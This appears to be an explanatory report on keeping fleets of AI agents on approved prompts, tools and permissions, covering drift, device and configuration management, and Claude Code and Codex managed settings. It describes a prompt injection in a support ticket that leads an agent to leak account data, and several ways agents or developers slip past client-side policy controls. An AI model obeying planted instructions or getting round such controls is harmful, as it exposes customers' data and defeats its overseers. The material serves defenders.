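# Keeping large fleets of AI agents on approved prompts, tools and permissions

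## Agents, fleets and what it means to be on policy

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a task and produces text. When that text contains a tool request, such as one to query a database or send an email, the software carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from the newsletter jellyfishresearch, notes that several definitions are in use and settles on much the same one as this.

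Older business automation also calls databases and sends emails, but in an order that a programmer fixed in advance. With an agent, the model's output at each step determines the next one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls this sequence of steps an execution path. The paper's customer-service agent retrieves a support ticket, looks up the account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. On another run, the same agent might skip the lookup or do it twice. The researchers have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

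Organizations seldom run just one agent. Each running copy is an instance, with its own session, memory and credentials. An organization's fleet is all the instances it is responsible for. Managing a fleet means keeping its instances within what the organization approved, even as people edit them, suppliers update them and they accumulate history.

### What one instance consists of

Kaptein and colleagues say an agent usually consists of a language model, tools, long-term memory and, in many cases, internal guardrails (checks that the developer builds into the agent itself). This list describes an agent's design, but someone who manages running copies of the agent needs a longer list.

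A supplier may offer several versions of the model at once. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request. Tools often come from MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Permissions determine which tools and data the instance may use, while credentials are the keys and passwords it uses to prove its identity to other systems. Memory is what the instance carries over from earlier work. The client is the program that runs the model, loads its settings and carries out its tool calls. It runs on a host machine, such as a cloud server or an employee's laptop.

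Take an online retailer that runs 5,000 copies of an agent for handling refund requests. The retailer approved one configuration, and every copy started with it. Some months later a few copies look like this:

| Part | Approved state | How a copy comes to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's spring release | An engineer returns 200 copies to the older release after complaints, then forgets them |
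| System prompt | Refund within 30 days of delivery; pass anything above $100 to a person | A regional manager changes 30 days to 60 for a holiday sale and never changes it back |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, email | A developer connects an MCP server for parcel tracking, and its maintainer later adds a tool that changes delivery addresses |
| Permissions | Refunds of up to $100 | Someone raises the ceiling to $500 to clear a backlog |
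| Credentials | One key per copy, valid only for orders, refunds and email | A team in a hurry pastes in an engineer's own key, which also opens the full customer database |
| Memory | Empty at launch | After weeks of conversations the copy holds a saved note that loyalty-card members get exceptions |
| Client | Current release | An old release ignores a security setting that the vendor introduced later |
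| Host machine | A restricted cloud server | A developer runs a copy on a laptop full of saved passwords |

Such differences are usually called drift, meaning a gap between the approved state and the actual one that opens after approval. In most of the rows, someone made a change for a reason that was sensible at the time. The parcel-tracking row is worse, because the retailer's own staff approved the connection and an outsider then changed what lay behind it. In the memory row, nobody changed a setting, and the copy drifted just by doing its job for a few weeks.

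The parts also depend on one another, especially the model and its surroundings. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model, and only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. So the 200 forgotten copies in the first row may well have a second problem. If the retailer has since rewritten the prompt and tools for the new model, those copies now run an old model with instructions nobody tested on it.

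An organization can notice any of this only if it has a record of what it approved. Microsoft uses what it calls an agent blueprint, a portable specification of an agent's identity, capabilities, constraints, data access and lifecycle. The consultancy BCG recommends a registry, a central inventory that records each agent's owner, configuration, tool definitions and version when a team deploys it. If an entry lists only an owner and a purpose, an administrator knows whom to call but has no approved prompt to compare with an edited one.

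The record also has to allow for differences that the organization wants. Copies that serve German customers need a German prompt and perhaps different refund rules. An instance is in its approved state when it matches the record for that instance, whether or not it matches other instances. Uniformity doesn't ensure that the copies are correct, either. If the approved prompt contains a mistake, all 5,000 copies can match the record and have the same mistake.

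### Three things that "on policy" can mean

Suppose the retailer's head of security wants to know whether the refund fleet is on policy. This could mean that every instance has the approved configuration. Software can check this quickly by comparing each instance's model name, prompt text, tool list and settings with the approved record, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) will reveal even a single changed character. However, a retailer that rents its model from a supplier can verify only which version it requested, and usually has to trust the supplier about what ran. The comparison also doesn't work for memory, which has no approved value after the first day, so the retailer must either clear it regularly or review it another way.

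A second meaning is that the instance can reach only what it should. Much of that access is set outside the instance, in the payment system's access lists, the database's grants and the network's rules, so an instance can have too much access even when all its settings match the record. This ordinarily happens, according to BCG, when one team builds an agent for one purpose, another team adopts it for something else, and the agent keeps permissions that nobody reviewed for the new job. An administrator can check what an instance can reach by listing the grants, or by attempting a forbidden call and confirming that the system refuses it.

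The last meaning, that the agent behaves as the rules require, is the one customers and regulators care about. A refund agent can break the rules even when its configuration and reach are both correct. Kaptein and colleagues describe a support ticket in which someone has planted instructions. The agent retrieves the ticket, the model treats the planted text as a command, and the agent discloses account data. Retrieving tickets and answering questions about accounts are both allowed, but combining them in this sequence breaks the rules. A more ordinary example would be three $90 refunds on the same $90 order, each under the ceiling.

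Reading prompts and access lists cannot settle whether such violations happen. The same agent may take different steps on the same task, so, in the paper's words, "there is no single behavior to verify". An organization has to watch what its agents do or test them on trial cases, and either method gives a rate of violations rather than a yes or no. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it does not show how high that rate is in practice.

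An instruction in the prompt lowers the probability of a forbidden action without preventing it, while access control removes a whole category of action, whatever text the model produces. In the refund fleet, the $100 limit in the prompt makes larger refunds rare, but the payment system's $100 ceiling blocks any single refund above that amount, even from a copy with a garbled prompt. Neither limit would prevent the three refunds of $90, because each is under $100.

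A copy can also behave well while its configuration or reach is off policy. The copy with the 60-day prompt might go a whole week without a request from a customer between day 31 and day 60, and so make no mistakes that week. The copy with the engineer's key might never open the customer database. The retailer should still fix both, because the next request could lead either one to break policy. A report that 99% of a fleet is compliant therefore means little until the reader knows whether the figure refers to configuration, reach or behavior.

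### What scale does to small error rates

If each of the 5,000 copies makes 200 tool calls a day, the fleet makes a million. Let one call in 10,000 be off policy, a rate that would look excellent in most human work, and the retailer has 100 off-policy calls a day, or 36,500 a year. (The inputs are illustrative. The multiplication is the point.)

The problem is hard to detect by watching a single copy. A copy that makes 200 calls a day makes an off-policy call about once every 50 days, so a supervisor who watched it closely for a month would more likely than not see nothing wrong.

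Testing before launch has the same problem. If one call in 10,000 violates policy, a trial of 1,000 calls has roughly a 90% chance of finding no violation (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.905). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 trial calls without a violation. The live fleet makes that many calls in 43 minutes. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that violations occur independently and that the trial cases resemble real ones, and neither assumption holds when an attacker plants instructions in support tickets.

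People can't read every call either. At ten seconds each, a million calls would fill about 350 eight-hour shifts. If the retailer instead used an automatic checker that caught every bad call and wrongly flagged just 1% of the good ones, it would get about 10,100 alarms a day, of which 100 would be real. Kaptein and colleagues similarly object to human approval as a general remedy because a fleet generates more requests than people can meaningfully review.

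If drift leaves 1% of the 5,000 copies with the wrong configuration, those 50 copies make 10,000 calls a day under settings nobody approved. That is far more than 100 bad calls scattered across correctly configured copies, but operators can identify the 50 copies and end the problem by repairing them. When the bad calls are scattered, there is no faulty copy to repair.

Counting violations also leaves out how much harm each one does. With the $100 ceiling in force, a hundred improper refunds a day cost the retailer at most $10,000, but the harm from disclosing a hundred customer records has no such limit, and the retailer can't reverse the disclosures.

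### How many agents organizations run

Published counts of agents per organization for 2026 range from a few dozen to half a million, mostly because the people counting define "agent" differently.

The largest figure comes from Microsoft's March 2026 announcement *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, which reported more than 500,000 agents visible across the company. Microsoft counted them with Agent 365, its own control plane (a central system for sending policy to a fleet and observing its state), which the announcement offered to customers at $15 per user per month. The announcement also said that agents were producing more than 65,000 responses a day for employees. That is about one response per agent every eight days, so the 500,000 figure must include agents that exist whether or not they are busy.

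In August, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) still put Microsoft's total number of agents in the hundreds of thousands, and noted that the registry helps administrators find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. The article also shows that such a count can understate the size of a fleet, since a single agent, Cowork, had 58,000 active users. One product name in an inventory may therefore stand for tens of thousands of separate sessions, each with its own history and possibly its own access.

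The US Defense Department grew its fleet even faster. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who counted over 103,000 agents as of mid-April, less than five weeks after staff received a Google tool for building them. The count includes anything staff made with the tool, which requires no programming. The official also reported about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one user using one agent once. That averages fewer than two sessions per agent per week. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a second official, Glassman, who also gave the round figure of 100,000 agents but said they had appeared in two weeks. The two officials roughly agree on the total, but how quickly the fleet grew remains uncertain.

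Surveys of ordinary businesses report far smaller numbers. Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, a software vendor's survey, found an average of 28 deployed agents per business and 49 at the largest enterprises. The numbers also depend on how an agent is defined. Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, also a vendor's survey, covered 740 senior executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 51% reported agents in live use, but only 24% had deployed anything that met Sinequa's stricter test for a true agent.

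The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. This is weak evidence about the size of fleets today, because it is a forecast and the announcement does not define an agent.

None of these figures counts running instances, the number used in the arithmetic above. They do show that the largest organizations already have far more agents than any committee could review one by one. They also suggest that the size of an inventory is a poor guide to exposure, since five thousand refund agents working all day could easily make more tool calls than half a million listed agents that are mostly idle.

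### Five views and three questions

Five established disciplines can help keep a fleet on policy. Device management locks the settings on every machine where an agent runs, as companies already do with staff laptops and phones. Configuration management puts the approved state in writing and uses software to restore any copy that differs from it. Identity and access control registers each agent under its own identity and limits what that identity can reach. Action checking places a policy engine, which is software outside the model, between the agent and its tools. The engine permits, refuses or escalates each call before it runs. Audit gathers evidence so that someone other than the operator can judge whether the agents followed the rules.

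These views differ on three questions. The first is whether agents with the same configuration behave the same way, or can act differently enough that locking their settings achieves little. The second is whether an organization can find all of its agents, including those that employees start without registering. The third is whether central control reduces risk or concentrates it in one system whose failure would affect every copy at once.

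## The device-management view: lock the policy on every machine

Companies had a similar problem when employees began to carry smartphones for work. Employees take these phones out of the office and can install apps and change settings that affect the employer's data. *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, includes among its threats a badly configured phone that connects to a company file share and exposes the files on it. The relevant settings are scattered across the operating system and individual apps, so a company can't count on every employee to get them all right. The usual answer is mobile device management (MDM), in which a central server sends settings to every phone and the phone prevents its user from changing them.

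A coding agent on a developer's laptop is a lot like that phone. It runs with the developer's own permissions and takes its settings from files the developer can edit. It gains new abilities when the developer connects an MCP server, much as a phone does when its owner installs an app.

There is a strong case for managing agents through device management. Many companies have already enrolled their laptops in a management system, so they can send out an agent policy next week without building anything. Locked settings also prevent problems, since nobody has to discover an unapproved MCP server later if the client blocks it from loading. Most of the drift in the retailer's refund fleet came from staff who made a sensible change and forgot to undo it, and a lock would have forced them to ask first.

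### How a company manages a phone

Management starts with enrollment, which ties the device to a management server and lets the two authenticate each other. The type of enrollment determines how much the server can control. Apple, for instance, reserves many restrictions for "supervised" devices, which normally belong to the organization.

The server then sends configuration profiles, which are files of settings such as passcode rules, network accounts and restrictions. The device receives the profiles when it checks in. Microsoft says a Windows PC newly enrolled in Intune, its management service, checks in every three minutes for 15 minutes, then every 15 minutes for two hours, then about every eight hours. Intune also notifies devices when a policy changes. If a device doesn't respond, Intune notifies it three more times, and a laptop that was off the whole time gets the policy at its next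 scheduled check-in.

The next step is compliance evaluation. The administrator writes rules, such as requiring disk encryption, and Intune marks each device as compliant or noncompliant based on what the device reports at check-in. A noncompliant device doesn't have to lose access immediately. Microsoft's *Configure actions for noncompliant devices in Intune* describes grace periods that administrators set in days or fractions of a day.

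Device management works because the access controls run outside the device. Microsoft's Conditional Access, a feature of its identity service Entra, can use the compliance result to block a noncompliant device from company resources. An employee may be able to remove the management software from a phone, but the phone then stops receiving company email.

Finally, an administrator can remotely erase a lost phone, or only the company's data on it (a selective wipe). Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Conditional Access* warns that a device may keep its access for several hours after a selective wipe, because the Exchange mail server caches access rights for six hours. The command is also dangerous if an attacker gains access to it, as the mass wipe at the medical-technology company Stryker showed.

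### Apple's declarative version

In Apple's original protocol, the server sends a command, waits for the result and uses it to determine the next step. Each task takes several round trips, and the server has to keep polling devices to check their state. Apple's 2021 talk *Meet declarative device management* introduced an approach in which the server sends a description of the state the device should be in, and the device stores the description, applies it and reports changes.

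The description consists of four kinds of declaration. Configurations hold the policies, such as a passcode rule. Assets hold data that configurations refer to, such as a certificate, so the server can replace a certificate without resending every setting that uses it. Activations group configurations and can attach a condition, such as "only on an iPad". Management declarations describe the organization and what its server supports. The device applies either all of an activation's configurations or none of them, so one invalid configuration blocks the whole group.

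Suppose an administrator lengthens the required passcode from six digits to eight:

1. The server sends the device a push notification, and the device contacts the server.
2. The device downloads a manifest, which lists an identifier and a revision token for every declaration meant for it.
3. It compares the manifest with the declarations it already holds, then downloads only those that are new or changed. It also notes which ones the server has removed.
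4. It applies the new rule and sends a status report.

At that point the phone may still have a six-digit passcode, because only the user can choose a new one. Apple built the status channel partly to reveal such gaps between declared and actual state. The server subscribes to specific status items, and the device reports each one once and then again whenever it changes. The device holds the policy and evaluates the conditions itself, which Apple says lets it stay in the desired state even without an internet connection.

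In 2021 this worked only on iPhones and iPads, and only with one type of enrollment. At its 2026 developer conference, Apple (2026) announced that "the standard for device management is declarative management", having previously called it the future. Apple's *What's new for enterprise in macOS Tahoe 26* gave a year's notice that the older software-update commands would be removed, and *WWDC26 device management updates* (2026) confirmed that they no longer work in any of the 27.0 operating systems. The older protocol still handles enrollment, authentication and the command to erase a device. Where an old profile and a new declaration both set a passcode policy, the device enforces the strictest settings.

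macOS 27 lets administrators list which programs may or may not run on a supervised Mac, according to Apple's pre-release notes, *WWDC26 app management updates* (2026). Apple designed this feature for software in general, but it may be the most useful addition for controlling agents. The rules identify a program by its code signature, so renaming a forbidden program doesn't get around the block. macOS refuses to launch a blocked app and shows an alert. Apple set the general release of macOS 27 for September 14, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS 27 Golden Gate*, so many company Macs may not have it yet. A company with macOS 27 could allow one approved agent client and block the others. An agent written as a script is harder to stop this way, because the program that runs is an ordinary interpreter such as Python, which developers need for other work.

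### Claude Code's managed settings

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It runs in a developer's terminal, code editor or desktop app. An administrator can use managed settings to block it from reading certain files, restrict its MCP servers, confine its commands to a sandbox (a fence that the operating system enforces around files and network connections), or disable the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic documents four places where the client looks for these settings, in this order:

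| Source, highest priority first | Where the policy sits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote settings | Anthropic's servers, or a gateway the organization runs, with a cached copy on the laptop | Owners of the organization's Claude account, or whoever runs the gateway |
| Operating-system policy | macOS managed preferences, or the machine-wide Windows registry | The MDM server, or anyone with administrator rights on the laptop |
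| Managed settings file | A system folder on the laptop | Anyone who can write to that folder, normally an administrator |
| User's Windows registry | The user's own part of the registry | The user |

By default, Claude Code uses the first source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most of the settings in the others. Suppose the retailer's IT team puts a list of allowed MCP servers in the MDM profile, and an account owner later sets a default model in Anthropic's online console. The console outranks the profile, so the allowlist stops applying. Claude Code gives no warning about the skipped source, although a developer who runs `/status` will see it listed. To prevent this, administrators can set the client to merge all the sources. They can also turn on a separate lock that makes Claude Code use only the managed MCP allowlist. Recent releases apply that lock if it is set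 in any administrator-controlled source, and take the allowlist from the highest-ranked source that has one.

Managed values override the developer's own, with several documented exceptions. Some are harmless because they only let a developer choose something stricter, such as a lower limit on how much effort the model spends. More seriously, a managed model is only a default, and a developer can pick another at launch unless the administrator also restricts the available models. Developers can also add entries to many managed lists, though they can't remove them. Extra entries are fine in a list of forbidden actions, but an allowlist that any developer can extend restricts little, so the administrator has to set the matching lock as well.

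Claude Code fetches remote settings at startup and then every hour. Most changes apply to running sessions, but a few, including a new default model, take effect only at the next launch. An administrator can require a minimum client version, which stops older releases from starting but doesn't end a session that someone has left open for weeks.

Some remote changes also need the developer's consent. If the new policy would run a shell command on the laptop or reroute its traffic, an interactive session first shows a dialog, and Claude Code exits if the developer refuses. The dialog gives developers some protection against a hijacked console, but it also delays the central policy until the developer accepts it.

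To confirm that a policy is in force, someone runs `/status` on the machine itself. That works well for a developer troubleshooting one laptop, but an administrator with 3,000 needs another tool to collect the results. With Apple's status channel, devices send this information to the server automatically.

### Codex: requirements and defaults

Administrators can set requirements and managed defaults for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* defines requirements as limits that users cannot override and managed defaults as starting values. A developer can change a default during a session, but Codex restores it at the next launch. A company might make "no network access" a default, because some tasks need the network, and make "always inside the sandbox" a requirement.

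If a developer requests a setting that a requirement forbids, Codex falls back to a compatible value and notifies the developer. For example, suppose the requirements allow two sandbox modes, one that can only read files and one that can also write in the project folder. A developer who tries to start Codex with full access to the machine gets one of those modes and a notice. This keeps people working and probably leads to fewer complaints to the IT department than an error would.

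Codex can take requirements from OpenAI's cloud service, an MDM profile on a Mac or a file on the machine, in that order of priority. Unlike Claude Code by default, Codex merges these sources setting by setting, so a lower-priority source supplies any setting a higher one leaves blank. But if a developer belongs to two user groups with different cloud policies, Codex applies only the first match, and the second doesn't supply settings the first leaves blank.

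Each entry on the list of approved MCP servers has a name and an identity, which is the launch command for a server that runs on the laptop or the web address for a remote one. Codex enables a server only if both its name and its identity match an entry, so a developer can't enable an unapproved server by giving it an approved name. An empty list disables every MCP server.

### When the policy server is unreachable

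A phone or laptop under ordinary MDM keeps its last settings when it loses contact with the server, so an outage only delays changes. The same is true of any agent policy that an administrator has installed on the machine. If the client must fetch its policy from a vendor's cloud, an outage may mean that it either starts without the policy or doesn't start at all.

If Claude Code has fetched settings before, it starts with the cached copy and warns the user in an interactive session. It doesn't apply some cached values, such as proxy addresses and credentials, until the server confirms them, so that an altered cache can't redirect the request that would correct it. On a machine with no cache, Claude Code normally continues without the remote policy, though settings installed on the device still apply. Even with a working connection, a first session can start shortly before its restrictions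 arrive.

Administrators can close this gap with a setting that makes Claude Code exit if it can't fetch fresh settings. Anthropic can also impose such a requirement on business accounts, and clients that get their policy from a company gateway already refuse to start in most cases when the gateway is down. But with this setting, if 3,000 developers rely on the agent and the policy server fails for two hours, none of them can start a new session during that time. Under the default, only machines that had never fetched a remote policy or had lost their cached copy would lack one.

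Codex looks for a valid, unexpired cached copy of its cloud requirements and, if it finds none, tries several times to fetch them. If that fails, OpenAI's documentation says, Codex continues without them. OpenAI signs the cached copy, which makes casual editing harder. But because the copy expires, a long outage could leave even a laptop that has fetched the requirements before running without them. Vendors change this behavior between releases, so an administrator should disconnect a test machine and see what the installed version does.

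For an enrolled fleet, it makes sense to install the most important limits through MDM and use the cloud for changes that need to arrive quickly. Anthropic also recommends device-installed settings for stronger guarantees, because the operating system can protect them from the user.

### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

OpenAI (2026) published its internal setup, which relies on much more than locked preferences. Requirements keep Codex in one of the two restricted sandbox modes. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks others (the published example is the text-sharing site Pastebin), and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Web searches use OpenAI's cached copies of pages instead of the live web.

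Staff must log in through ChatGPT, and only to the company's own workspace, so their activity stays under the company's controls and in its logs. Codex keeps login credentials in the operating system's secure store. Command rules let routine actions, such as viewing a proposed code change, run outside the sandbox without a prompt, while other commands need approval or are blocked. A second agent, instead of a person, reviews some requests to act outside the sandbox.

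OpenAI delivers all this through cloud requirements, macOS managed preferences and local files, so that it can keep one baseline and still test different settings on particular teams. It also records what users type to Codex, but it advises customers to leave that off unless their policy explicitly allows storing prompts. A company that copies OpenAI's internal setup should therefore decide deliberately whether to record prompts.

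The article describes what a company with strong reasons to be careful chose to lock, but it gives no figures for blocked actions, bypass attempts or incidents, so it doesn't show how well the locks have worked.

### Finding and blocking agents on the laptop

Client settings have no effect on agents the company never approved. To find them, device-management and security vendors have started to inventory agents as they do other software.

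Microsoft announced in May 2026 that Intune and Defender, Microsoft's security product, would find and manage local agents, starting with OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install on their own computers. In the preview, administrators can detect OpenClaw and block common ways of running it, but only on Windows machines enrolled in Intune. A new block takes between 15 minutes and 8 hours to arrive, which matches the ordinary check-in cycle. That is quick enough for an unwanted app, but an agent that makes a call every few seconds can make thousands of calls in eight hours.

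Blocking is also imprecise. *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune*, a guide for administrators, explains that the OpenClaw controls restrict Node.js and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, two general-purpose environments where local agents often run. Microsoft warns that the controls may miss some ways of running an agent and may disrupt legitimate software that uses the same environments. This disruption could be serious on a developer's machine.

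Detection covers more products than blocking does. Defender recognizes more than 20 local agents on Windows and macOS, including Claude Code and Codex, and shows, for example, whether a user has switched on automatic approval. It can also list the MCP servers configured for an agent. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one local agent, so a developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders appears as a single entry.

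For Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent, Defender can also check activity during a session. It does this through the agents' own hooks, which are points where the client runs outside code, so this protection depends on the client running the hooks correctly.

Fleet, a device-management company, covers Linux as well as Mac and Windows. Mitchell (2026), in *Fleet launches AI governance tools for employee devices*, reported in October that Fleet's inventory includes agents, plugins, skills and MCP servers, and connects to the company's existing tools for policy and repair. Fleet can also show what employees send to AI tools and what comes back. Some employees will reasonably dislike this monitoring, and a company should tell its employees before turning it on.

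All of these products see only the machines that run the vendor's software, which leaves out personal laptops and many servers.

### One unapproved MCP server

Suppose a developer at the retailer wants parcel-tracking data and finds an MCP server for it in a public code repository. It is a small compiled program that runs on the laptop and contacts a tracking company's website. The developer adds it to an agent's settings without asking anyone. What happens depends on which products the retailer uses and how it set them up:

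| Product and setup | What it checks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a managed allowlist and its lock | Whether the managed list includes the server | The server doesn't load. The developer can run `/status` to see which managed source is in force |
| Claude Code with a managed allowlist but no lock | The managed list and the developer's additions | The developer adds an entry and the server loads, unless a denylist blocks it |
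| Codex with an approved list | Whether both the name and the launch command match an entry | Codex disables the server |
| macOS 27 with a program allowlist | The program's code signature | macOS blocks the program |
| Intune's agent blocking, in preview | Whether OpenClaw is on the machine | Nothing, because this is a different program |
| Defender's discovery | The MCP settings of agents it supports | If Defender recognizes the setup, the security team can see the server in its portal. Discovery alone doesn't stop it |
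| Fleet's inventory | AI tools and MCP servers on the machine | The server appears in the inventory, and the retailer's own policy decides what follows |

If an administrator turns on the lock in the first row but no source supplies an allowlist, Claude Code loads every server that isn't on the denylist. An administrator who turned on "managed servers only" could easily assume that it would load none.

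Suppose the retailer approves the server after a review. The name and launch command will still match if the maintainer later adds a tool that changes delivery addresses, because the allowlist identifies the connection and doesn't check what the server offers. A launch command is also fairly weak evidence of identity, since another program could run under the same command. The macOS rules are stricter because an administrator can approve one exact build by its hash, but then every legitimate update needs a new approval.

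The developer may not need an MCP server. If the agent can run shell commands, it can fetch the tracking page with `curl`, a standard download program. Anthropic notes that a rule against `curl` matches the command as the model writes it, so it misses `curl` when the model calls it by its full path or from inside another shell. A sandbox that limits network destinations blocks all of these calls, because the operating system checks where the connection goes, however the command is written.

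### Where the lock fails, and what defenders add

NIST left laptops out of its phone guidance because the security controls available for them are "quite different". On a phone, the operating system enforces the policy on apps, which can't easily get around it. Claude Code and Codex mostly enforce policy on themselves, by reading the rules and then limiting what they do. A modified client can skip that step, and a different client doesn't read the rules at all. Anthropic says that managed settings apply only to Claude Code, and it calls server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On an unmanaged device, a user can bypass them without administrator rights.

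A developer can bypass the remote policy by accident. Claude Code doesn't fetch the remote settings if it is configured to use another model provider or a nonstandard API address. An automated job that signs in with a key from Anthropic's separate developer console doesn't receive the settings the company configured for its staff accounts. A policy installed on the machine would still apply in both cases.

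When a developer starts Claude Code on Anthropic's servers instead of the laptop, the session can't read the laptop's MDM profile, so the company has to send the policy through the remote route as well. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs on Claude Code but doesn't fetch the Claude Code settings from the console. It normally reads the device policy when it runs on the laptop, but it has no device policy to read when it runs remotely. A company that tests its settings in a terminal could therefore miss sessions that they don't cover.

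This view mostly doesn't cover the refund fleet either. Its copies run on cloud servers rather than on devices that employees hold, and server administrators usually rely on configuration management to continuously undo unapproved changes.

Defenders reply that companies shouldn't rely on client settings alone and should put some controls in the network. Microsoft's Entra network controls can restrict agents on employee devices, including OpenClaw, to approved web destinations. Anthropic's tenant restrictions limit which organizations' Claude accounts people can use from the company's network. These controls work even if the client doesn't enforce the company's policy, but only on traffic that passes through them, so they don't cover a personal laptop on home internet.

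Companies can also limit agents by restricting credentials. An unapproved client can do little to company systems without a key to them. But local agents run with the user's permissions, so a key saved on a developer's laptop may work as well for an unapproved agent as for the approved one. This control is much more effective if companies issue short-lived keys for specific tasks and keep powerful keys off laptops.

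The strongest limits are those enforced by the systems that agents call, such as the retailer's refund ceiling. Conditional Access can block a laptop that has fallen out of compliance. On macOS 27, Apple's App Attest lets a service check cryptographically that a genuine, unmodified app is connecting, if both the app's developer and the service support it.

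## The configuration-management view: declare the approved state and repair drift

Administrators of server fleets have dealt with drift since the early 1990s. Configuration-management software compares each machine with its written description, corrects any difference, and repeats the process every few minutes or hours. Apple's declarative device management applies much the same idea to phones.

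The method suits the retailer's refund fleet well because it would have reversed the regional manager's holiday-sale edit without anyone having to remember the edit. It also corrects changes that a lock failed to prevent.

The people who developed configuration management disagreed about whether repairing a machine is enough or whether administrators must control its entire history. The question matters again because agents accumulate history much faster than servers do.

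### Divergent, convergent and congruent fleets

*Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) sorted fleets into three conditions. In one of these, divergence, machines drift away from their starting baseline. A fleet is probably divergent if its staff describe different methods for changing live machines, adding the same change to the build for new machines, and applying it to machines that were down at the time. According to the paper, almost every company's fleet was divergent.

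In a convergent fleet, machines move toward a baseline that describes only part of each machine. The staff typically manage a few hundred files or fewer. The rest of the disk is unmanaged, and nobody can tell whether a difference there will break a future update.

In a congruent fleet, every machine fully matches a description of everything on its disk except user data and logs. The test is whether the staff could rebuild their oldest and most complicated machine by replaying years of administration in about an hour, unattended, and restoring only the user data from backup. If a machine stops matching, Traugott and Brown advise treating it as a security breach, correcting the cause and rebuilding the machine, because the staff can't be sure what else changed.

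This definition covers the contents of the disk and leaves out what the machine does. A disk is finite, so software can compare all of it with the baseline, but no set of tests can cover how a machine would respond to every possible input. Two machines that pass the same tests today can also react differently to next year's update because of a file that no test touched.

The argument carries over to an agent's prompt and its conversations, although an agent's behavior can vary even under a fixed definition.

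### Why the order of changes might matter

Traugott and Brown predicted that the cheapest way to keep two machines behaving identically is to make the same changes on both in the same order. Suppose two software packages each include their own version of a shared library. The package installed last overwrites the other's version, so two machines that install the same packages in different orders end up running different versions of the library.

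The configuration tool makes this harder to predict because it runs on the machine it is changing. It depends on that machine's libraries and settings, so an early change can alter how the tool carries out a later one. The paper compares such a machine to a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that rewrites its own program. No general procedure can work out what every such program will do, so the administrator has to test, and a test covers only the sequence tested. Eight changes can occur in 40,320 orders. At an hour per test, trying them all would take 4.6 years. Writing down the order that worked and replaying it everywhere takes much less work.

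Most pairs of changes surely don't interact, and the paper accepts that some never will, but it argues that proving this for a given pair costs more than keeping the order. It presents all this as a thought experiment that hasn't been proved mathematically. The evidence that ordered changes cost less is mainly the authors' own experience with ISconf, a tool they work on.

They also allow an exception that is useful for agents. If an administrator replaces the entire contents of a disk at once, the order of earlier changes no longer matters. That is a lot of work on a server, but an agent's prompt, tool list and settings may fill only a few pages, so the retailer can replace all of them every time. The retailer still has to update the agent and the systems around it in the right order. For example, a new prompt that mentions a new refund tool will fail if it arrives before the tool does.

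### Burgess's alternative: the same end from any starting point

Mark Burgess introduced CFEngine, an early and influential configuration tool, at Oslo University in 1993. In *Testable System Administration*, he compares its method to satellite navigation. The driver enters a destination, and the device finds a new route whenever a road is closed, whereas a list of turns from a fixed starting point would fail at the first closure.

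Each CFEngine rule describes a property that should hold. The software tests for the property and acts only if it is missing. For example, a rule might require that the module list in a web server's configuration file include PHP and exclude a module with a security hole. CFEngine adds PHP if it is absent, removes the insecure module if it is present, and leaves the rest of the file alone. Running the rule a second time changes nothing, which is called idempotence. Burgess calls the approach convergence, because repeated runs bring a machine to the same state from any starting point.

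If every rule affects a separate property, the order of the rules doesn't matter. Burgess concedes that real systems don't fully meet this condition, because software packages bundle many changes together. So he largely agrees with Traugott and Brown about the difficulty but draws the opposite conclusion. He would manage the properties he can separate and keep repairing them. He likens wiping and reinstalling a faulty machine to tearing down a building to change a lightbulb.

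*Configuration Synchronization* (2013), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, estimates that teams concentrate such rules on the 5% to 20% of a server that matters most to them and leave the rest at its defaults. The tools of the time also removed only what someone had listed for removal, so a program that nobody anticipated would stay installed.

If the retailer's rule only requires each copy to have the order-lookup, refund and email tools, a copy that also has an unapproved parcel-tracking server still complies. So the rule has to give the complete tool list and remove everything else.

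Teams that have a repair tool don't always use it for repair. In his slides *Cfengine some facts*, Burgess complained that many users ran CFEngine only while installing machines.

### How often to repair

Figures on how quickly servers drift are scarce. The best known comes from the company behind CFEngine, which had a product to sell. *Continuous Configuration Management* (Ryd, 2012) describes an unnamed customer that ran over 6 billion checks a day and automatically repaired more than 100,000 unplanned changes during a workday. The customer said that without those repairs, an average of 5% of its servers would drift out of compliance every day.

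If each setting was checked every five minutes, CFEngine's default, the 6 billion daily checks covered about 21 million settings, and the 100,000 repairs affected at most one in 200 of them. The share of servers affected could be higher, because each server has many settings and one wrong value puts it out of compliance.

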